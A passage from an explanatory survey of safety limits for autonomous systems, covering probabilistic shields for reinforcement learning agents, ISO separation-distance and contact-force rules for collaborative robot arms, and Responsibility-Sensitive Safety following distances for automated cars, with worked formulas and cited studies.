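| Drone delivery, small grid | 100%; 24.0% | 20.7%; 0% | 20.7%; 0% | 100%; 24.2% | 65.6%; 20.0% |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 100%; 91.2% | 16.0%; 0% | 16.0%; 0% | 96.7%; 58.6% | 74.3%; 20.0% |

The pessimistic shield was no more useful than banning all risk. The optimistic shield allowed nearly three times the permitted risk on the large grid, and the true figure may have been higher because the simulated runs lasted only 50 steps. The shield built from a log used all of the permitted risk on both drone tasks without exceeding it.

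That shield needs data from an agent that repeats the same histories. In most cases it came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps. But for an agent that moved at random on the small drone grid, it allowed 72.2% of choices, the same share as the zero-risk shield, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a long history. A version that ignored history allowed 81.2% for that agent, but only 23.9% for the reward-seeking agent on the same grid.

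### Making the agent declare its plan

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield permits all safe policies and no others. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the shield receives more information than that result assumes. With each action, the agent must also assign a "violation budget" to every possible next state, which is the probability of harm allowed from that state onwards. The shield accepts the action and its budgets if the expected budget after the action is no larger than the current one.

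On the forked route, the robot starts with a budget of 10%. It can assign 20% to the north road and nothing to the south, or the reverse, because either choice averages 10%, but it can't assign 20% to both. Because the robot commits to these amounts before it knows which road it will get, the shield no longer has to rely on an assumption about what the robot would have done on the other road.

The drawback is that the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Heck and colleagues' shields work with any finished agent, but this one needs an agent that can state budgets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose the budgets in their experiments. The approach builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which needs exact probabilities.

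Budgets can also express more elaborate limits. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli require a probability of at least 90% that the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 60%. They suggest a human might take over in such states. Their shield excludes probability distributions over actions rather than single actions, so it may let an agent take a risky action one time in ten but not every time.

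### What a limit costs in reward

Loosening the limit can suddenly let an agent do much more. In the slippery corridor, the shield that Heck and colleagues built from logs allowed 2% of the reward-seeking agent's choices under a 5% limit, 20% under a 10% limit and 97% under a 20% limit.

Whether a strict limit lowers an agent's reward depends on whether dangerous actions earn more than safe ones. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling in. They set the shield's threshold at 1% in some runs and 0.1% in others, which in effect determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. Under both thresholds, the agents earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell in. Unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. This is a favourable case for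 shielding, because the safe path also led to the goal and every fall lowered the reward.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where the dangerous option offers a higher reward. In one, the agent first chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward road where it may slip at any step. Unshielded agents earned an average reward of 9.57, and 40.1% of their runs were unsafe. Shielded agents earned 5.12 and had no unsafe runs.

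The shield allowed at most a 5% chance of harm within the next 100 steps. When Brorholt and colleagues shortened this window to 75 steps or fewer, with the threshold still at 5%, agents went back to taking the lucrative road and the share of unsafe runs returned to 40.1%. By the time the danger fell within the shorter window, the agent was already committed to the road.

In another task, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could drag it in. Looking further ahead made it steadily safer and poorer:

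| Steps the shield looked ahead | Average reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

An engineer who reports only the threshold has therefore left out much of the ban's definition.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Engineers rarely know the exact chance that a robot will slip. They can estimate it from trials, but the estimate can be too low. If a robot has not slipped in 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of slipping runs from 0 to 3.6%. After 1,000 trials without a slip, the upper limit falls to about 0.4%.

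A robust shield uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks this action, while a shield based on the best case allows it. If the true risk is 12%, the robust shield has blocked an action that was within the limit, for lack of data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields that treat estimated probabilities as exact. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state of simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man. With small and moderate samples, the non-robust shields often broke the safety limit while earning high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less until more samples were available. With very few samples, the estimated intervals for the probabilities were sometimes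 so wide that no robust shield existed. The researchers measured safety on only 15 runs for each of three random seeds, too few to confirm a small probability of harm, so the main evidence for the robust shields is the proof. Its guarantee holds with 95% confidence, because the true probabilities may lie outside the estimated intervals.

Drawing these samples requires a simulator in which the agent can crash freely. Brorholt and colleagues instead let the agent gather data as it learns, in a setting where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. By default, they recompute the shield every 1,000 runs, using a method from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that builds shields from a fixed set of data. The method doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so the problem with the two shortcuts remains.

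A cautious shield blocks untried actions along with those known to be dangerous, so it can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the shield is too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues address this by having the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick any action at random. Without these exceptions, agents in two of the five tasks failed to find better routes. However, the exceptions mean that the shield no longer enforces its threshold during training, when a learner is most likely to do something harmful.

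In the gravity task, agents earned a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe runs when the shield was computed from the true probabilities. When the shield had to learn the probabilities, it was about as safe, but agents earned only 8.27.

Caution about the data also did not always make agents safer. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of runs under the robust shield ended unsafely, despite its 5% threshold. The shield usually found no action that met the threshold, so it fell back on the actions that looked safest. These tended to be the actions the agent had tried most, because more data had narrowed their intervals. As a result, the shield kept the agent on a familiar, mediocre route when a safer one may have existed.

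*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that doesn't need a complete world model. Instead, it learns to estimate the probability that an entire multi-step manoeuvre will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than a shield that judged single steps, with equal performance on the task. But because the estimate is learned, it can be wrong, and an error can let harm through just as an error in a world model can.

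## Keeping industrial robots at a safe distance from people

Most of the shields described so far have run only in simulation, but factories have spent about a decade applying a simpler ban to robot arms that share a workspace with people. A robot cannot directly check the underlying instruction, "do not injure a worker", because an injury can be measured only after it happens. Engineers instead give the robot a safety envelope, a set of limits on distance, speed or force that it must stay within.

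The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the best-known envelope in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. It covers four ways for robots to work with people, two of which set a measurable ban. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before anyone reaches it. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them.

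### Adding up the distance

The specification calls the smallest permitted gap the protective separation distance, $S_p$:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose an arm is moving at $v_r = 1.0$ m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at speed $v_h$. The arm takes $T_r = 0.1$ s to react and another $T_s = 0.4$ s to stop.

| Term | What it allows for | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 0.5 m/s |
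|---|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | The person's approach until the robot has stopped | 0.80 m | 0.25 m |
| $v_r T_r$ | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
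| $S_p$ | Total | **1.40 m** | **0.85 m** |

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that engineers assume 1.6 m/s for the first speed when nothing measures how fast the person is moving. This matches the walking speed in ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place safety devices around machines. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), that standard assumes 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Using that speed would raise the total here to 1.6 m.

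The robot's own figures also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation of 0.236 m for a commercial arm, the UR10e, using a top speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 0.05 m. This excludes the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m, which would increase the separation to about 0.44 m.

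A robot can work closer to people if it slows down. If it brakes at a constant rate $a$, and $M$ is the sum of the intrusion allowance and the measurement errors, the highest speed allowed at distance $d$ is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - M)} - aT_r - v_h$$

In the example, $a$ is 2.5 m/s², $M$ is 0.3 m and the person's assumed speed is 1.6 m/s. The arm may then move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.4 m away and at 0.62 m/s when they are 1 m away. It must be still when they are 0.46 m away. Many cells use a coarser version with three zones, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes as green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop.

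Like the water-tank shield, this rule guards against the worst case its model allows, here a person walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s. The model leaves out running, so a proof based on a 1.4 m gap does not cover someone running at 3 m/s, who would need 2.1 m. Someone standing still would need only 0.6 m, so in that case the rule over-restricts the robot by 0.8 m.

### Before anyone uses the smaller figure

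If a sensor measures the person's approach at 0.5 m/s, the formula gives a distance of 0.85 m. But the sensor measures the person's current speed, and the formula depends on their speed over the next half second. Suppose the person is 0.85 m away and speeds up to 1.6 m/s just as the robot begins to react. The person and the arm meet 0.36 s later, with the arm still moving at about 0.35 m/s, even if every measurement was exact and the person did not reach out.

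So an engineer would first have to show that nobody in the cell can speed up that much in half a second, or add an allowance for it. The sensor must also track the nearest part of the nearest person, since a worker standing still can move a hand at 2 m/s. If a machine blocks the sensor's view of someone, the system has to go back to an assumed speed of at least 1.6 m/s. The reaction time must include the time the sensor takes to compute a speed, and at the slower walking speed every extra 0.1 s adds 0.15 m to the gap.

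The whole chain from sensor to brakes must then be as reliable as the standards require for a safety function, and an ordinary camera is not reliable enough. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensors with certified real-time tracking of people have begun to reach the market, following a 2022 technical specification.

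Parma and colleagues' own controller estimates a person's speed and acceleration, and predicts how small the gap would become if the robot braked now. They assume the person's acceleration stays constant during braking and rely on a fixed margin of 0.25 m to cover the error. They conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but in a test with a real arm and live tracking, the robot was at times still moving towards the person when the separation was below the permitted minimum. The person's motion had changed faster than the estimate, and the arm could not reverse at once. They suggest a larger margin, which would use up some of the space that the prediction saved.

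### What the 2025 edition made binding

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, listed the four ways of working with people but gave few details. ISO/TS 15066 supplemented it, and the 2025 edition absorbed most of that supplement. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the texts clause by clause and locates the separation formulas in Annex L of the standard's second part, which covers complete robot installations. That annex is normative, so a company that claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

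The limits on contact have a weaker status. The new edition keeps their values but places them in Annex M, which ISO (2025) labels informative, meaning it gives guidance. The difference may be small in practice, because the binding text refers to that annex, and Hartmann and colleagues report that companies must now measure contact forces and pressures.

The 2025 edition also requires companies to protect safety settings against unauthorised changes and to use checksums to detect any changes that occur. Schneider's condition that a program must not be able to tamper with its monitor applies to robot arms too, because anyone who can enter a shorter stopping distance into the controller can shrink the protected space without moving a sensor.

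### Allowing contact below the threshold of pain

A separation rule makes little sense when a worker and a robot hold the same workpiece. An alternative, called power and force limiting, allows contact but limits how hard it can be at each of 29 places on the body. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil from the blow, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps the body part against something.

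To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body region as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the ingredients: the maximum force $F_{\max}$, the region's stiffness $k$, and the effective masses of the robot, $m_r$, and of the body region, $m_h$. A spring pressed with force $F_{\max}$ stores the energy $F_{\max}^2/2k$, and the energy of the collision must not exceed it. That gives

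$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

Suppose the body region has a force limit of 150 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg, which are made-up but plausible values. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could then move at up to 0.50 m/s, and a 12 kg arm at up to 0.31 m/s. This rule therefore suits light, slow arms. Hartmann and colleagues expect that faster applications will often do better with separation monitoring or a fence.

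Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that some of the limits came from a study in which experimenters slowly squeezed 100 people at 29 places on the body until it began to hurt. The limits for blunt contact were unverified estimates from the literature, and the specification treated them as preliminary.

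Behrens and colleagues therefore ran new tests on 112 people. They pressed a metal or foam block against the body, or swung a weighted pendulum into it, and increased the load until the person reported slight pain. Men and women had different thresholds in some body regions, so a suitable limit depends on who works in the cell. The team reports no threshold for the neck muscle because its doctors judged that a blow there could damage vital nerves.

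The choice of percentile matters as much as the measurements. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* follows the specification in using the third quartile of the thresholds as the representative value. Three quarters of the people tested had thresholds at or below that value, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt most of them. The study also found that pain began below the specification's limits. When the load was raised to the most that people could bear, only a few had even minor bruises, so the limits probably protect better against injury than against pain.

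The data also cover slow squeezing better than impacts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* notes that most earlier studies looked only at pinching or clamping, and its own clinical trial tested impacts at just two places on the body because time and money were limited.

The rule fails for sharp tools because pressure is force divided by area. Behrens and colleagues pressed with a metal block 14 mm square, with rounded edges. A force of 150 N produces about 77 N per square centimetre under that block, but 15,000 under a tip of one square millimetre. A robot that measures only force would register the same contact in both cases. ISO/TS 15066 therefore allows no sharp shapes on the robot's surface, but a smooth arm can still pick up a sheet of metal with a cutting edge. The limits also don't protect against heat, because a hot soldering iron burns skin at forces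 far too small to bruise it.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfenced factory robot with a soldering iron in one arm. The robot slows to speeds in line with the contact limits when someone enters an outer zone, and stops when anyone enters an inner one.

### What the distance costs in output

In a 2025 German survey, 75% of companies that install robots said that safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and then measures the loss of performance in two working factory cells.

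Both cells had a fixed protective field, and the robot stopped whenever a laser scanner detected anything inside it. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people passing by keep triggering stops. Shrinking the field avoids those stops but forces the robot to move more slowly, unless it can brake harder. With the braking and reaction figures from the worked example, shrinking a field from 1.744 m to 1.435 m would lower the top speed from 1.29 to 1.03 m/s.

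The researchers recorded people's movements over several shifts, replayed them against each possible field, and chose the field with the smallest expected loss of time. In one cell, this cut the safety distance by about 17%. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The new fields still met the separation rule, so the gain came from choosing better fields without loosening the ban. The camera only produced a recommendation for the safety engineer, and an error in its tracking could not make the robot less safe.

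That comparison was between two fixed fields. To compare fixed with dynamic separation, Bajrami and colleagues cite 2022 work by Scalera and colleagues, whose controller continually resized the zone around the robot according to how quickly the robot could stop. The controller reduced total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of ISO/TS 15066. That figure is a best case, and the tracking of people was idealised.

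Parma and colleagues tested how much the assumption about human speed reduces a robot's performance. They simulated an arm doing a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds beside a person whose movements had been recorded. They compared three controllers that all adjusted to the person's distance. One assumed the person was approaching at 1.6 m/s, and the other two predicted the person's motion.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of normal |
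|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 1.6 m/s, stays on its path | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Predicts motion, may leave its path within limits | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |
| Predicts motion, may leave its path freely | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |

The jump from 41 laps to 789 can't be attributed to prediction alone, because the second controller could also dodge and it missed 7% of its waypoints, which in a real pick-and-place job might mean parts left behind. The difference in average speed would account for about a fivefold increase in laps, but the actual increase was about nineteenfold.

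Kim and colleagues' soldering robot, which worked on a live production line, had a more typical slowdown. It needed 159 seconds per motor when uninterrupted, but averaged 172 seconds over a run of 108 motors that took about 5 hours and 10 minutes. Slowing, stopping and waiting for people to load parts therefore added roughly 8% to the time per motor. A separation rule slows a robot only a little when a person comes near every 12 to 15 minutes, as here, but it can cut output to almost nothing when someone works beside the robot all day, as in Parma and colleagues' simulation.

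### What each installation has to decide

No standard can certify a robot arm as safe to work beside, because the danger depends on what the arm does. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the second part of ISO 10218 on the grounds that only a whole application can be verified as collaborative. The standard's introduction contrasts a small, dangerous load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

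The company that installs the robot must therefore carry out a risk assessment to identify which parts of the body the robot could hit or trap, where to measure the forces, and how people might foreseeably misuse the cell. The 2025 edition adds a specific assessment of contact with the head and face. It also makes the table of verification methods advisory instead of binding, which leaves more freedom in how to verify the result. The standard excludes the hazards of the material being processed and of dangerous loads such as molten metal, as well as places open to the public. The separation formula covers only the robot itself reaching a person, not a part that flies out of the gripper.

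This work is slow and depends heavily on judgement. In the German survey, 43.8% of reported implementation problems concerned the risk assessment, which companies described as largely subjective. An overly restrictive protective field can also stay in place because changing an approved field means repeating the assessment. Partly for this reason, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any company beyond their first two. They recommend choosing the field before the cell opens, although nobody will have observed how people move around it by then.

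The formula is even harder to apply to humanoid robots, because a robot that balances on two legs cannot simply cut its power and stay put. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that the stopping time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the boundary meant to keep people away. The researchers limited its speed and route, used the longest stopping time measured, and did not claim that the resulting distance was certified.

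## Safe following distances for automated cars

A factory robot can usually make itself safe by stopping before anyone reaches it. A car that stops on a motorway may still be in danger, because the car behind may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes self-driving technology, therefore proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which bans an automated car from causing a crash but not from being in one. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defines blame using distances that a computer can check and responses that it can require of the car.

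### Why the ban is not on crashes

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Any of them could swerve into it, and the car can do nothing to rule that out. If a shield's world model allowed other drivers to do anything, the shield would have to keep the car out of this position. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that every highway with more than two lanes leads to it, so a ban on all crashes amounts to "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) reaches the same conclusion.

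They also rejected proving safety by counting miles. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

Mileage has turned out to be more informative than this suggests, at least about injuries. Britain's Department for Transport, in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), cites research by the driverless-taxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than with human drivers. But by the RSS paper's figures, human drivers would have had only about two fatal accidents over that distance, too few to compare deaths.

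RSS instead formalises the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A human driver meets this duty by preparing for mistakes that others can reasonably be expected to make, not for every conceivable one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the duty to five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

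### The distance to the car in front

For the first rule, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard without warning. The smallest safe gap is then

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ \ \rho\,\frac{v_r + u}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}, \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

Here $u$ is the highest speed the rear car can reach before it starts to brake. The three terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the distance it then needs to stop, and the distance the front car covers while braking. The values in this table are illustrative and don't come from any law or manufacturer.

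| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$, $v_f$ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
| $\rho$ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| $a$ | The most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| $b$ | The least the rear car will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $B$ | The hardest the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The rear car covers 10.4 m during its response time and may have reached 21.5 m/s by the end of it. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop, for a total of 68.2 m. Subtracting the 25 m that the front car travels while braking leaves a minimum gap of 43.2 m. The separation distance for factory robots has no such subtraction, because the person there is walking towards the machine.

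The chosen values determine how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long, drives at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the minimum gap, each lane carries $72{,}000/(d_{\min}+5)$ cars per hour.

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Gap | Cars per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | about 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | about 2,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | about 1,350 |
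| 4 m/s² | No limit | 68.2 m | about 980 |

Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² lets two thirds more cars through, but the car must then brake that hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe. This is unpleasant for passengers and may be impossible on ice. The last row assumes the car in front can stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

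Underestimating how hard the front car can brake is dangerous. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 43.2 m, which allows for the front car braking at 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the gap is 5 m too short and the rear car hits the front car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h.

### Why one check at a time is enough

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum. The rear car must then make a "proper response." During the response time, it may do anything except exceed the acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small.

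The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is an induction over the whole drive. It starts at a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no crash, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car starts its proper response at that moment. The formula makes the safe gap large enough that a car responding this way cannot hit the one in front before the gap recovers or the rear car stops. If the rear car stops, it stays put until the gap is safe. In either case, the argument repeats from the moment the gap is safe again.

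A computer therefore has to check only the present gap and response. It need not search minutes ahead for a harmless-looking move that leads to a crash. Traffic with many cars is no harder, because the computer can calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest. This works only because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind, a requirement that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead.

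The guarantee depends on the front car braking no harder than $B$ and never rolling backwards. It also requires the rear car to measure speeds and distances correctly, react within $\rho$, and brake at least as hard as the formula assumes.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of the proof for driving along a lane. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, and also proved the model optimal in that direction. They then translated the model into Python by steps that preserve the proof, and ran the code in a simulator. Monitors derived from the model measured how well the simulated cars matched it.

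### Who is to blame when a car cuts in

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, with no gap along the road, so RSS also defines a minimum sideways gap. This gap must be large enough that if both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then straighten out, a small margin remains between them. A situation is dangerous only if the gap along the road and the sideways gap are both too small, and the one that became too small last determines who must respond and how.

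When two cars are level and one begins to drift toward the other, the gap between them lengthwise is already unsafe. The sideways gap becomes unsafe last, so the drifting car has to stop drifting. The other car is already doing what the basic rule requires by holding its lane. If they collide, the drifting car is responsible. A computer can determine all of this from recorded positions and speeds, without knowing what either driver intended.

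Once the other car has failed to respond properly, the fifth rule requires the blameless car to make an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so without breaking a duty to anyone else. When looking for such a manoeuvre, the car assumes that the offender will carry on as before. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page gives the example of an object that suddenly appears ahead. The car must veer into the next lane if that lane is clear, even if this violates rules about lane markings.

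Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly at all times, no cars collide.

### Agreeing on what other drivers might do

A car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because setting them means deciding what drivers may expect of each other. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner based on an extended version of RSS, cites studies that analysed the parameters on German motorways and calibrated them with recordings of everyday driving.

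The standards body IEEE took up part of this task in IEEE 2846, published in 2022. For a set of common driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. These assumptions concern physical quantities such as speed and acceleration. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the aim as safer driving without unnecessary constraints on the car. Manufacturers can also use the assumptions in safety models other than RSS.

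The standard specifies which quantities need a limit but leaves engineers to choose the values, so two manufacturers could both work from it and still keep quite different following distances. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives methods for choosing values to suit the circumstances, updating them as a scene unfolds, and checking them against the safety model's output (IEEE 2024). The IEEE working group warns that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

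### The robot that freezes in a crowd

A machine that allows for too many possible movements by the people around it can fail to move at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this the "freezing robot" problem. When their robot has to cross a crowd, a conventional planner predicts each person's path separately. Because anyone may turn or speed up, the area each person might occupy grows the further ahead the planner predicts. Soon these areas cover the room, so the planner rejects every path forward and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour.

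*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can fail to find a way through a crowd even if it has perfect forecasts of where everyone will walk. Suppose a row of people is coming towards it shoulder to shoulder. If their paths are fixed, there is no gap. In reality, the people would move apart for someone walking the other way, but a planner that treats their paths as independent of its own cannot take this into account. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot that expected nobody to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

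Trautman's model instead gives a probability to all the paths together, including the robot's:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p(f^i \mid z)\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

Here $f^R$ is the robot's path, $f^1$ to $f^n$ are the people's paths, and $z$ is everything observed so far. The indices $i$ and $j$ run over the robot and the people, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The first product contains the usual separate predictions. The second makes a set of paths unlikely if any two walkers come close at the same time $\tau$, where $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between them, $h$ sets what counts as too close, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly walkers avoid each other. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if two walkers are in the same spot, about 0.4 at distance $h$, and almost 1 at three times that distance.

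In the most probable sets of paths, everyone then gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path from the best set. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will always make way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. If someone refuses to move, the robot's observations gradually outweigh its expectation of cooperation, and it goes around them.

Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours, with overhead cameras tracking the diners. At close to one person per square metre, the fullest version of the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. Another, which reacted only to its immediate surroundings, could not handle more than 0.55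 people per square metre. Restricting the robot too much did not make it safer here, because a robot that finds no acceptable path may take an erratic one.

Trautman's planner offers no guarantee because it relies on what people will probably do. The lack of a guarantee is easier to accept at walking pace than at 20 m/s. RSS keeps a guarantee by relying on others only within stated limits, but it too has to let a car make them adjust a little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because a car waiting for such a large gap would block traffic.

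### What the distances leave out

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that everyone will always follow the rules exactly. This is a fair objection to the theorem about a road with no collisions, but it applies less to the rear-end guarantee, which needs only one car to follow the rules and the car in front to stay within its limits. The paper still uses RSS to classify each action in simulated traffic as proper or improper, which helps to assign responsibility for a crash.

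Blame also depends on circumstances that distances do not capture. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the example of a blocked road where a car can pass only by briefly entering the oncoming lane. Whether that is responsible depends on context, and the paper suggests learning levels of responsibility from data. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, would rather make the written rules more detailed, with versions for cities, motorways and different driving cultures, and different duties when a car is signalling. I find this more promising because people can inspect a written rule before any car follows it, but a rule about signals works only if the car can reliably see them.

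Hasuo also accepts that RSS can sacrifice comfort, progress and fuel efficiency. One remedy is to let the car plan to swerve as well as brake. A car that can rely on steering round an obstacle needs less room in front of it, so the rule permits shorter following distances. The proof must then also cover the space beside the car.

A harder problem is that a car can cause harm without breaking any rule. Suppose an automated car brakes at 8 m/s² because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, and a driver following too closely runs into it. The automated car stayed within the braking limit for a front car, so the driver behind is at fault under RSS, but the injuries are the same whoever is at fault. A car could also block the exit of a fire station while keeping a safe distance from everyone around it. Because RSS defines fault and not harm, a company's cars could obey it completely and still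 be in many crashes.

Like shields, safe following distances depend on accurate measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect any object. The second system helps less when the same conditions, such as fog, can make both fail.

### How the United Nations states the duty

International regulators use a comparison with a human driver, rather than the RSS formula, as the general test of safe driving. In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the Department for Transport, the new regulation requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a standard that nobody has fully defined.

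The regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late January 2027. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July. Governments then have six months to object. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect within about a month.

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, does contain a checkable distance. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane. According to the copy on the legal site Lexploria, these systems must keep at least a minimum following distance, except when another vehicle cuts in. The regulation could be this specific because it covered a narrow range of driving conditions. The original version, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists.

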